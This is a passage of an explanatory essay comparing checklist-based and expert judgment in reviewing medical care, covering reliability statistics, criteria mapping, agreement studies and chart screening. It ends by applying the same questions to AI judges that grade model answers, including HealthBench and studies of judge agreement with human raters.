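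Later results have been more favorable to checklists. When examiners used both checklists and ratings to assess hospital doctors in their first four years of specialist training, ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not at only one of 27 stations. The two rose equally at 13 stations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hodges and colleagues, because these doctors were all still in training. Checklist scores may rise while people are learning what to do, then level off or fall once they have learned what they can leave out.

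A systematic review from 2015 pooled 45 studies that had used both methods in simulations. It gives three kinds of reliability:

| | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

So examiners agreed hardly any better with checklists, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap. In the English chart reviews, by contrast, doctors on average agreed much more when they used explicit criteria. Agreement varies a lot between individual examinations. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, which used simulated emergencies in children, agreement was above 0.9 with both methods. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, agreement between examiners using checklists was only 0.30 on whether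 residents had acted correctly and 0.39 on whether they had acted in time. Examiners may still disagree about an item written in advance, especially if they have to interpret a word like "correctly".

Global ratings may be more reliable in examinations than in chart review because candidates differ so much, even if examiners are no more careful than chart reviewers. If candidates range from beginners to experts, and the real differences between them have 3.5 times the variance of the examiners' errors, reliability is 3.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.78. Care may vary much less among patients in the same hospital, which would lower reliability. Examiners also watch the same short performance, while two chart reviewers may notice different pages of a long record.

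The 2015 review found an average correlation of 0.76 between checklist scores and global ratings. Random disagreement between examiners lowers that figure, and correcting for it gives 0.76 ÷ √(0.78 × 0.81), or about 0.96. The corrected figure implies that the two methods would rank candidates almost identically if there were enough examiners, but it is probably too high. When one examiner fills in both forms, as one of Regehr's surgeons did, a mistaken impression can affect both scores, which raises the correlation without making either score more accurate.

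These studies are also a limited test of judgment. Most of those in the review assessed surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia, where the task was already settled and the candidate had to carry it out well. A surgeon who performs every step of an operation perfectly scores full marks on a checklist even if the patient didn't need the operation. Hodges and colleagues came closer to testing decisions, because their doctors had to diagnose the patient, and checklists did worse in their study than in any of the others.

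### Criteria that depend on earlier findings

Some defenders of explicit criteria accept that flat lists miss a good deal but think better lists would not. In the 1970s Greenfield and colleagues developed criteria mapping, in which the reviewer applies an item only if earlier findings call for it. Donabedian, despite his doubts about explicit criteria, called this kind of branching "particularly promising".

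Here is a short invented branch for the patient with heart failure. A real one would need exact limits for the kidney results.

1. Was her ejection fraction 40% or below? If not, stop.
2. Did the doctor check her kidney function before choosing treatment? (scored)
3. Were her kidneys working poorly, or had an ACE inhibitor harmed them before? If so, go to 5.
4. Did the doctor prescribe an ACE inhibitor or a related drug? (scored, then stop)
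5. Did the doctor either withhold these drugs and prescribe other treatment, or start a very low dose with close monitoring? (scored)
6. Did the doctor arrange further blood tests? (scored)

The woman's doctor scores 3 out of 3, compared with 0 out of 1 under the bare criterion. A doctor who knew about last year's episode, prescribed a standard dose anyway and arranged no blood tests would score 1 out of 3, compared with 1 out of 1 under the bare criterion. Unlike an exception for any documented reason, the branch also checks whether the reason was a good one. Either of the approaches the two cardiologists preferred would pass item 5, though the item cannot show which was better.

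Greenfield, Kaplan and colleagues (1978), in *Physician Preference for Criteria Mapping in Medical Care Evaluation*, compared a criteria map with two flat lists. They used the charts of 66 women with signs of a urinary tract infection at a family practice in Los Angeles. They defined care as inadequate if it met less than 60% of the criteria that applied.

| Method | Number of items | Charts rated inadequate |
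|---|---|---|
| Long list | 40 | 66 (100%) |
| Short list | 7 | 27 (41%) |
| Criteria map | 97, of which about 5 applied to each patient | 15 (23%) |

The long list included everything that a doctor might do in the most complicated cases, so even good routine care failed. The short list and the map disagreed about 23 of the patients. (These counts can't all be exact. If care failed for 27 patients under one method and 15 under the other, the number of disagreements must be even.) Ten physicians read a summary of each disputed case, with each method's verdict and reasons, and chose the better assessment. At least seven of the ten chose the same assessment in 12 cases, and in 11 of those they preferred the map.

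In one disputed case, a woman had pain over her bladder and burning when she urinated. Her doctor gave her an antibiotic for ten days. The laboratory then found too few bacteria to confirm an infection, and the doctor didn't order another urine test. The short list counted the missing test against the doctor, but the map didn't, because a woman with a negative result and no earlier infections didn't need a second test. Eight of the 11 cases where physicians preferred the map involved complications or unusual symptoms, as Morehead would have expected. In the other 11 disputed cases, which were mostly straightforward, the physicians had no clear preference.

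This is good evidence that the map's verdicts were better explained than the short list's, but weaker evidence that they were right. The physicians saw both assessments before judging the care, and the reasons behind the map's verdict may have been persuasive partly because they contained more detail. The physicians also worked at the university where the map was first developed, though none of them had helped write the criteria. Nobody reviewed the 43 patients on whom the two methods agreed, so both could have been wrong about some of them. Greenfield and colleagues noted, however, that mapping had matched patients' outcomes in an earlier study of chest pain.

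They also found no correlation between how the short list and the map ranked the patients, although both were explicit and an abstractor could apply either to the same charts. When a study finds that explicit review disagrees with experts, the fault may therefore lie in the particular list rather than in the use of written criteria.

The study did not test whether different abstractors would agree when using the map. Branches could make agreement harder, since an early mistake sends the abstractor down the wrong path, while a mistake on one item in a flat list doesn't affect the rest. If two abstractors agree on each branching question 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will follow the same path through three questions in about 86% of cases (0.95³).

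A map also depends on what the doctor looked for. In Greenfield's map, a reviewer who finds no mention of a symptom proceeds as if the patient didn't have it. If the doctor never asked about vaginal discharge, the reviewer skips the items about examining for its cause, so a careless doctor may face fewer criteria than a thorough one. This is why the invented branch has an item on kidney function. Without it, the reviewer would go straight to item 4 and give full marks to a doctor who never tested the kidneys and prescribed the drug that nearly destroyed them. A designer can add such items only for possibilities they think of beforehand, and they may not think of a rare disease that the doctor overlooked.

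Adding branches soon becomes laborious. Six possible complications can occur in 64 combinations, and ten in 1,024. Many combinations need no special rule, but somebody has to work out which ones do. Greenfield's team needed 97 items for an infection that they described as relatively straightforward in most women. Mapping works best where experts already know how the exceptions should change treatment. If they don't, the designer has to either accept several answers or enforce one that the evidence doesn't support.

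## Do explicit and implicit review reach the same verdict?

Two studies of US veterans' hospitals found that scores from explicit criteria mostly agreed with the ratings of experts who read the same charts. If the criteria left out most of what matters in clinical judgment, the scores and ratings should have conflicted often. These studies are the strongest evidence against the idea that explicit review becomes more reliable by becoming less valid.

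### Agreement in veterans' hospitals

Ashton, Kuykendall and colleagues (1999), in *An empirical assessment of the validity of explicit and implicit process-of-care criteria*, scored the hospital stays of about 2,500 patients with heart failure, diabetes or lung disease at 12 hospitals. They used equally weighted explicit criteria, explicit criteria with unequal weights, and structured implicit review. The three methods ranked care in similar orders. This was to be expected of the two explicit scores, which apparently differed only in their weights, but the implicit scores agreed with them too. The researchers concluded that all three methods seemed to measure the same thing, presumably quality, and preferred explicit review because its reviewers agreed with each other more.

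*Quality by Any Other Name?* (Kerr, Hofer and colleagues, 2007) compared three methods of judging care, using the records of 621 patients at 26 facilities. Two methods used explicit lists, one with 38 measures covering six conditions and prevention, and the other with 372 measures covering 26 conditions and prevention. In the third, physicians gave overall ratings of the same patients' care. The correlations below are for preventive care and are adjusted for random error. The last column shows how many of the 26 facilities each pair of methods would be expected to place in the same half of the ranking if scores follow a bell curve. Chance alone would give 13.

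| Methods compared | Adjusted correlation | Facilities in the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings and 372 measures | 0.89 | 22 |
| 372 measures and 38 measures | 0.73 | 20 |
| Physicians' ratings and 38 measures | 0.67 | 19 |

Verdicts from the long list agreed more closely with the physicians' verdicts than with those from the short list. How much a list covers may therefore matter more than whether reviewers use one.

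Prevention is an easy case, though, because it consists largely of tests, vaccinations and advice that most patients of a given age should receive. Critics of explicit criteria would expect fewer conflicts there than in, say, the diagnosis of breathlessness. Kerr and colleagues found that agreement was particularly high for prevention and diabetes, and moderate to high for most other kinds of care.

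### Ranking care and passing it

Brook and Appel reached a very different result in 1973, when they applied five methods to the same cases. In three, experts judged the process of care, its outcome, or both together, without written standards. The other two applied explicit criteria, one to the process and one to the outcome. As noted earlier, care was adequate for 2% of patients by explicit process criteria and for 63% by implicit judgment of outcomes.

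Brook, McGlynn and Cleary think there is good reason to believe the 2% figure. They argue that if the criteria rest on sound evidence, the other 61% missed care that could have helped them, even if they recovered anyway. This is a good argument against judging care by its outcome, but it doesn't show that an expert judging the process would have been wrong to pass more than 2%.

A low pass rate may also reflect the pass mark more than the criteria. If doctors met each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, and care passed only if it met all of them, 11% of patients would pass a list of 10 criteria and only about 1% would pass a list of 20. An expert who forgives small omissions would pass far more patients, yet could still rank them in the same order as the list does. A rank correlation like the one Ashton's team used would then show perfect agreement. Conversely, the English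 doctors' average scores were close under the two methods, although individual patients' scores diverged.

Even the ranking can depend on how the criteria are combined. *Combining Multiple Indicators of Clinical Quality* (2007) found that different ways of computing an overall score can change conclusions about both relative and absolute quality. Suppose one doctor meets 9 out of 10 criteria for every patient, and another meets all 10 for half of her patients and 6 for the rest. The first doctor scores higher on the average share of criteria met (90% to 80%), but the second scores higher on the share of patients for whom every criterion was met (50% to 0%). An apparent conflict between explicit and implicit review may therefore come from the scoring rule, which the designer could change without changing the criteria.

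### Hospitals and individual patients

The results from veterans' hospitals also seem to conflict with those of Weingart and colleagues, whose nurses and physicians agreed about the quality of surgical patients' care no better than chance. But two methods can agree about hospitals and disagree about patients. Here is an invented example with 100 patients in each of two hospitals:

| | Failed by explicit review | Failed by implicit review | Failed by both |
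|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Under both methods, Hospital A fails three times as many patients as Hospital B. Within each hospital, though, the number of patients who fail under both methods is what chance would produce (30% of 30, or 9, at Hospital A and 10% of 10, or 1, at Hospital B), so kappa is zero. A health ministry could use either method to choose which hospital to inspect, but a doctor at Hospital A whose care failed under one method would have a 70% chance of passing under the other.

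Explicit and implicit review agree most easily when comparing large groups. In a study described by Brook, McGlynn and Cleary, teaching hospitals ranked first, other urban hospitals second and rural hospitals last on explicit process scores, implicit process scores and adjusted death rates. Three random rankings would all match only once in 36 times, so this is decent evidence that the measures had something in common. It doesn't show that they would agree on how two particular teaching hospitals compare.

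Averaging over patients doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, a study of 20 English hospital trusts, reviewers looked for errors in the notes and rated the overall quality of care. The averages for each trust were much more reliable than single reviews, and about 70% of the variation between them reflected real differences between trusts. But the correlation between error rates and quality ratings was only 0.168, which could easily be due to chance, and correcting for random error raises it only to about 0.24. Both measures came from reviewers' judgments, so the low correlation can't be attributed to a conflict between explicit and implicit review.

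### Why raw agreement is lower

Kerr's adjusted correlations estimate how well the methods would agree if their scores contained no random error, so they are the right figures for deciding whether the methods measure the same thing. But the scores people use do contain random error, so they agree less closely than the adjusted correlations indicate.

Hofer and colleagues developed their form for structured implicit review as part of the same 26-site study, and found a reliability of 0.46 for one review of diabetes care. Suppose that explicit review has a reliability of 0.88, as it did for the English doctors, and that the error-free scores of individual patients have a correlation of 0.89. The correlation between one explicit score and one implicit score would then be:

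0.89 × √(0.46 × 0.88) ≈ 0.57

Although the two methods measure nearly the same thing, with a correlation of 0.57 they would put only about 69% of patients in the same half of the ranking, compared with 85% if there were no errors. Some of the disagreement in studies of individual cases is therefore due to unreliable experts and not to anything missing from the criteria.

### Broad lists and narrow lists

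McAuliffe defended explicit criteria by arguing that a list can reveal skills it doesn't cover, provided that the elements of good care are correlated. The high correlation between physicians' ratings and the 372 measures fits this argument, but the evidence for extending it from one kind of care to another is weak. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary report weak positive correlations between how well hospitals treated heart attacks and how well they treated heart failure and pneumonia. At several health maintenance organisations (insurers that also organise care), good performance in prenatal screening was not closely correlated with good follow-up of abnormal results. When researchers compared six teaching hospitals on six medical and surgical treatments, the ranking changed with the treatment.

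A serious problem with short lists is that they can miss poor care in areas they don't measure. In 1996 the most widely used system for comparing American health plans had nine indicators of quality, of which five measured preventive care. A plan could do well on those and still be poor at treating serious illness. A list of 372 measures avoids some of this problem by sampling many more kinds of care, but it takes longer to apply and more work to keep up to date.

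### When both methods share a fault

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they don't lead to the same mistakes. In both veterans' studies, the reviewers worked from patients' records, so a hospital with fuller notes could score well under every method, even after adjustment for random error.

Suppose the error-free explicit and implicit scores each have a variance of 1. Quality accounts for 0.50 of it, the fullness of the notes for 0.39, and something specific to each method for 0.11. The two scores share the first two components, so they correlate at 0.89, the same as Kerr's best result. But each score correlates with quality at only √0.50, or 0.71.

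Healthcare Economist quotes three other reasons for caution from Kerr and her colleagues. The first is that explicit lists might miss most of the important decisions and still agree with experts, if the elements of good care occur together, as McAuliffe supposed.

Their second point, which is more awkward for supporters of implicit review, is that years of education about explicit measures may have taught the physicians to think of quality in the same narrow terms. If so, the methods agreed because the physicians had learned to judge by the listed criteria, and the agreement is little evidence that the list captures good judgment. Reviewers from a health system with no such measures would provide a better test.

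They also warned that agreement depends on the patients, since some measures may suit mild but not severe disease. Suppose that two methods agree on 95% of ordinary patients and disagree on every exception to the usual rules. Overall agreement is 90% if 5% of patients are exceptions, but 57% if 40% are, as might happen in a clinic for frail people with several illnesses. The woman with heart failure and failing kidneys would hardly affect the result of a large study of ordinary patients, even if the criteria always got cases like hers wrong.

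### Do the scores predict what happens to patients?

Both methods can be tested against patients' outcomes as well as against each other. Ashton and colleagues compared patients who were readmitted to hospital within 14 days with those who were not. Explicit scores were generally lower for the readmitted patients, and the difference was statistically significant for readiness for discharge in heart failure and diabetes, and for the admission work-up in lung disease. Implicit scores were also lower for these patients, but the difference was significant only in diabetes.

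The apparent advantage of explicit review may come more from its reliability than from its content. With the English doctors' reliabilities of 0.88 for explicit review and 0.52 for implicit review, researchers would need about 1.7 times as many patients to detect the same underlying difference with implicit review. Explicit review also had separate scores for different stages of the stay, which gave it more chances to produce a significant result.

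Weissman, Ayanian and Chasan-Taber (1999) found the two methods more evenly matched. They studied 1,758 Medicare patients with pneumonia or heart failure in four states, and asked panels of physicians to define which readmissions might indicate poor care during the first stay. The table shows how much lower quality scores were for patients with such a readmission than for patients with none. The differences are in standard deviations and are adjusted for severity of illness.

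| | Explicit review | Implicit review |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Heart failure | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The p-values imply a margin of error of about ±0.17 on each, so the figures give no sign that either method predicted readmission better. If the reliabilities were again 0.88 and 0.52, the differences without measurement error would average about 0.22 for explicit review and 0.26 for implicit review. These are too close to show that either method captured much more of what matters for readmission.

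The differences were also small. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen readmitted patient would have a lower quality score than one who wasn't readmitted about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weissman and colleagues concluded that readmissions were not useful for identifying patients who had received inferior care or for comparing hospitals.

The difference in deaths is larger. Kahn and colleagues, in *Measuring quality of care with explicit process criteria before and after implementation* (1990), scored the care of 14,012 Medicare patients with five conditions. For the four medical conditions (all except hip fracture), the quarter of patients with the best scores had about 5 fewer deaths per 100 within 30 days of admission than the quarter with the worst. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary describe these as quarters of hospitals, but Kahn's team compared patients.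 Comparing patients weakens the evidence a little, because a patient who is already dying on arrival may get less of the standard treatment for that reason, and adjusting for illness helps only if the chart shows how ill the patient was.

*Changes in quality of care for five diseases measured by implicit review* (1990) used structured implicit review for 1,366 patients with the same conditions. Of those whose care the reviewers rated very good, 17% died within 30 days, compared with 30% of those whose care they rated very poor. This 13-point gap isn't comparable with the 5-point gap between the top and bottom quarters in Kahn's study, because the extreme ratings probably covered fewer patients than those quarters did.

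Hindsight may also have made these reviewers harsher when a patient died, as it may have done with Weingart's physicians. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients die for reasons unrelated to the quality of their care. If reviewers call the care very poor for 5% of the survivors and 10% of those who died, they will give this rating to 40 survivors and 20 patients who died. The death rate would then be 33% among patients whose care was rated very poor and 19% among the rest. Hindsight alone could create a gap of about the size found in 1990. Explicit criteria are less prone to this bias, because knowing that a patient died doesn't change whether the chart contains a prescription.

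For whole hospitals, the link between process of care and death rates is unreliable. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford reviewed 36 studies in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* (2007). The studies contained 51 comparisons of care with death rates adjusted for patients' risks. Better care went with lower death rates in 26 comparisons and higher death rates in 9, and the other 16 showed no correlation. In three of the 26, the result depended on a single unusual hospital. Still, if care and death rates were unrelated, results in the two directions should have been about equally common.

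The studies included both explicit and implicit reviews, but the main results don't separate them, so those results can't show which method is better. Pitches and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency may be due partly to differences in patients' risks that the adjustment missed, and partly to aspects of care that studies rarely capture, such as how vigilant nurses are. Many hospitals also have too few patients for differences in death rates to be clear.

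McAuliffe distrusted outcomes as a standard partly because different outcomes often give conflicting results. In data that Brook published in 1973, assessments based on patients' symptoms and on their activity levels had a correlation of only 0.19. Their correlations with physical evidence of disease were 0.04 and 0.01. When outcomes are so weakly correlated, even an ideal process score could not have an average correlation above about 0.62 with the three of them. A weak correlation with one outcome is therefore poor evidence that a review method is invalid.

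### Explicit review as a first screen

If explicit review is cheaper and experts handle exceptions better, a hospital could use explicit criteria to choose which charts the experts read. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 charts contain poor care, and that the criteria flag 70% of these (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 85% of the other 900 (their specificity). The experts would then read 205 charts, 70 with poor care and 135 with acceptable care. The criteria would miss the other 30 charts with poor care.

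Experts would take about 63 hours to read 205 charts at the English doctors' pace of 18.5 minutes per implicit review, compared with 308 hours for all 1,000. Someone else would still have to apply the criteria to every chart, which would take about 325 hours at the English doctors' pace for that task. The saving comes mainly from using lower-paid staff.

Experts make mistakes too. Suppose that they recognise 80% of poor care and approve 90% of acceptable care, and that their errors are independent of the screen's.

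| Method | Poor care found (of 100) | Acceptable care wrongly criticised (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit screen alone | 70 | 135 |
| Experts read every chart | 80 | 90 |
| Experts read only the flagged charts | 56 | about 14 |

Screening followed by expert review finds fewer of the poor cases than either method alone, but it wrongly criticises far fewer doctors. That suits a hospital deciding whom to discipline. A hospital trying to find every dangerous mistake might do better with a screen that flags more charts. Among 1,000 charts, 100 of them with poor care, a screen that caught 90% of the poor cases and correctly passed 60% of the rest would flag 450 charts and miss 10 poor cases. A screen that flags every chart is no help, though. Greenfield's 40-item list would have sent all 66 charts to the experts and saved them no time.

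Which cases are missed may matter more than how many. If abstractors missed the 30 charts through random oversight, the experts still see a fair sample of poor care. But if those charts involve wrong diagnoses followed by perfect treatment of the wrong disease, the experts never see the cases where the hospital needs them most. Weingart's physicians found problems that the nurses' criteria had missed, especially bleeding after procedures. A two-stage system would have sent them those charts only if the nurses had flagged something else.

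Choosing hospitals by their death rates is another way to screen, but apparently a poor one. Pitches and colleagues describe a simulation in which 10% of hospitals gave poor care. A quarter of the deaths at these hospitals were preventable, compared with 5% elsewhere. Screening for high death rates identified only 35% of the poor hospitals, and nearly half of the hospitals it identified were not poor ones. Screening by pneumonia deaths alone missed 90% of the poor hospitals.

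A hospital can check its explicit screen by also giving the experts a random sample of the charts that passed. In the example, 795 charts pass and 30 of them contain poor care, so a sample of 100 would include about four of those 30. That is enough to show that the screen misses some poor care, but not to measure how much. Even if the experts judged every chart correctly, the estimate for all 795 could easily be anywhere from almost none to about 60. The experts should read the sampled charts mixed in with the flagged ones, without knowing which are which, because a reviewer who knows that a chart failed the screen may look harder for something wrong.

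## When AI judges agree more, do they come closer to human experts?

AI systems produce far more outputs than people could read, so the companies that build them often use a language model as the reviewer. This AI judge usually follows a rubric, like the technician with a form. Researchers can change one part of the rubric, rerun the same judges on the same outputs and compare the results with human ratings. This is close to the experiment Donabedian proposed in 1966, and it costs far less than running one with doctors.

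### How HealthBench grades an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for mistakes. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that an answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

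Suppose the woman with heart failure asks a chatbot whether to restart the ACE inhibitor she took last year. An invented rubric might contain these criteria:

- tells her not to restart it without speaking to her doctor (+8)
- mentions the risk to her kidneys (+6)
- says which symptoms need urgent care (+4)
- suggests a dose (−9)

An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 12 out of 18, or 67%. If it also suggests a dose, it scores 3 out of 18, or 17%.

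The judge, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks each criterion separately. Under the prompt reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), it decides whether the answer meets the criterion, "not whether the response is good or not". If a criterion describes a fault, such as suggesting a dose, an answer without that fault should therefore get "not met". *Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for this kind of grading, says that marking criteria separately reduces halo effects, where one impression influences every mark. Dharmar's paediatric reviewers may have had this problem when their five ratings rose and fell together. As *JHealthBench-L* (2026) notes, the input to HealthBench's judge still shows whether a criterion carries positive or negative points, and therefore which verdict would favour the answer.

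### How the judge compares with physicians

To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians mark some of the same answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs an answer with one of 34 criteria that many conversations share.

GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians, measured by macro F1, was 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge agreed with. Physicians gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that marked everything as met would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated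 the check on 3,000 cases and found a macro F1 of 0.707.

The physicians also disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two physicians, and chance would have produced about 65% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.36. This is low for explicit criteria, and it shows that writing a criterion in advance doesn't make it easy to apply. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the criteria. The models labelled about 70% of them as calling for a value judgment, but agreed only moderately about which ones.

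Hofer's reviewers of chronic disease agreed less where the medical evidence was weak. In HealthBench, genuine medical uncertainty did not affect how often physicians disagreed. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but explained only about 3% of the variation.

Comparing the AI judge with physicians' verdicts checks a small part of its grading. The verdicts cover only criteria shared across conversations, but when *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the 41,180 criteria each belonged to only one conversation. The comparison also doesn't test whether the criteria are the right ones.

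### Three kinds of agreement

A judge agrees with itself if it gives the same verdict when it marks the same answer again. It can also agree with other judges or with human experts. The first two kinds of agreement don't guarantee the third. A judge that marks every criterion as met would always agree with itself and with any other judge that did the same, but physicians would reject 23% of its verdicts.

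Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, measured all three. They wanted to know whether rewriting the parts of a rubric that judges dispute would make the judges agree more with one another, and whether it would also bring them closer to people. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored three sets of texts that people had already rated:

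- **SummEval:** 400 news summaries, which three experts had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- **HealthBench:** 1,000 of the cases that physicians had marked.
- **USR:** 360 chat replies, which three people had rated for six qualities, including how natural and engaging they were.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into clauses. Together with HealthBench's 34 criteria, this made 75 clauses. The judges marked a fifth of the texts clause by clause, which showed where they disagreed most. The editor read the texts they had disagreed on, along with their reasons, and rewrote 23 of the most disputed clauses. For about half of these clauses, it also had examples on which all five judges agreed. It never saw the human ratings. The judges then scored the remaining texts with both the old and new rubrics.

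Judges might agree more after any rewriting that adds detail and examples. To control for this, the same editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from those it had left unchanged. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, but recorded them in their own files, not in an outside registry.

They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

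Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It also works for more than two reviewers, and on a rating scale it can treat a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. An increase counted as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| | Change in alpha | Alpha compared with the control | Change in agreement with people |
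|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, so the judges' disagreement fell from 42% to 35% of what chance would produce. Rewriting other clauses left alpha at 0.572, which suggests that the choice of clauses mattered.

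Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. For SummEval, the measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of summaries that the judges and experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.501 with the old rubric and 0.494 with the new one. A tau of 0.5 means that the judges and experts ordered about 75% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. At the upper end of the interval for the change, the judges would match the experts on about one more pair in 100 with the new rubric.

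Neither HealthBench nor USR showed an effect that met the study's criteria. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The editor had also changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the HealthBench cases. Alpha would have had to rise by about 0.33 on those cases to rise by 0.05 across all of them.

### Does the SummEval result show that the extra agreement was empty?

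The SummEval result rules out a large improvement, but one was unlikely anyway. The study measured agreement with experts using the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging had already removed much of their random error. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one judge, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of 0.87 with the old rubric and 0.90 with the new one. By the attenuation formula, this would raise agreement with the experts by less than 2%, from 0.501 to about 0.51. The study's interval includes that increase, so rewriting the rubric could have removed real errors and still produced this result.

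Rewriting randomly chosen clauses, as a control, barely changed agreement among the judges. But their agreement with the experts was 0.516 in the control, compared with 0.494 after rewriting the disputed clauses. Agreement with people was also higher in the control on HealthBench and USR. The intervals for all three differences include zero, so this is only a hint that rewriting disputed clauses can lower judges' agreement with people.

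Han and Kim suggest a reason. Judges might disagree about whether a summary should lose marks for including a minor but accurate detail. If the editor rewrites the clause to say that it should, the judges will agree more, but on the wrong reading if the experts tolerated such details. An editor that never sees human ratings has no basis for choosing the experts' reading. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small number of human ratings or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

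Not all the judges became more consistent with themselves, either. When they scored the same SummEval texts repeatedly, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed between runs 24.6% of the time with the old rubric and 21.4% with the new one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure rose from 8.6% to 11.3%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed a HealthBench verdict between runs, but it still made mistakes. In a preliminary test, one criterion was supposed to fail any answer that asked the user for more information. Haiku and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly passed an answer that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the answer failed, but then passed it.

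This is one preprint, and its results may depend on the choice of models. Three of the judges and the editor came from one company, and the other two judges were small models. The editor rewrote each clause only once. Two of the three sets of texts were summaries or chat replies, which didn't require anyone to decide what to do. The HealthBench answers come closest to clinical decisions, but the study found no effect on them in either direction that met its criteria.

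### What else could judges be agreeing about?

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that AI judges often agree because they respond to the same surface features, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. They collected 105,600 evaluations by having three judges score texts from 32 language models on 100 writing tasks, at 11 randomness settings. One text was an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. Two judges gave it 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10, and none of the three noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

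The researchers then had each judge write down relevant knowledge and possible biases, and write its own rubric before scoring. The judge that had given 9.3 now gave 6.5, another gave 3.7, and the third stayed at 9.9. For texts from two of the models, this procedure reduced the correlation between judges by 21% and 34%. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was shallow. But judges with different rubrics are partly measuring different things, so agreement might have fallen even if the original scores had been sound.

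A further experiment shows how much a shared rubric format can increase agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlations for the two models' texts were 0.22 and 0.25. When the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Without human ratings, the researchers could not tell whether the headings focused the judges on what matters or distracted them from it.

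They also found that judges agreed less about texts from better models, and took this as a sign that surface features can't separate good texts from one another. But correlations also fall when the texts are all of similar quality. The model with the lowest average score, 1.22 out of 10, was among those the judges agreed about least, which fits this simpler explanation better.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with people. In one part of the study, five AI judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two AI judges, two people, and an AI judge and a person.

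| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

For acceptability and hallucinations, AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but agreed much less with people. Random error can't explain this gap, because it would also lower agreement among judges and among people. Correcting for random error, by dividing the agreement between judges and people by the square root of the product of the other two columns, gives 0.83 for task quality, 0.58 for acceptability and 0.67 for hallucinations. These figures estimate how closely the ratings of an unlimited number of judges would match those of an unlimited number of people. Judges therefore seem to share a standard for acceptability that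 differs from the one people share, and adding more judges won't remove the difference.

Mukherjee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by estimating what happens as a panel of these judges grows. Even an unlimited panel would match two people's average rating of acceptability or hallucinations slightly less well than a third person does. Their figures imply correlations of about 0.40 for the panel and 0.43 for the person on acceptability, and 0.43 and 0.44 on hallucinations. A company that could afford only one human rater might therefore do almost as well with a large panel of AI judges, though a panel of people would do better than either.

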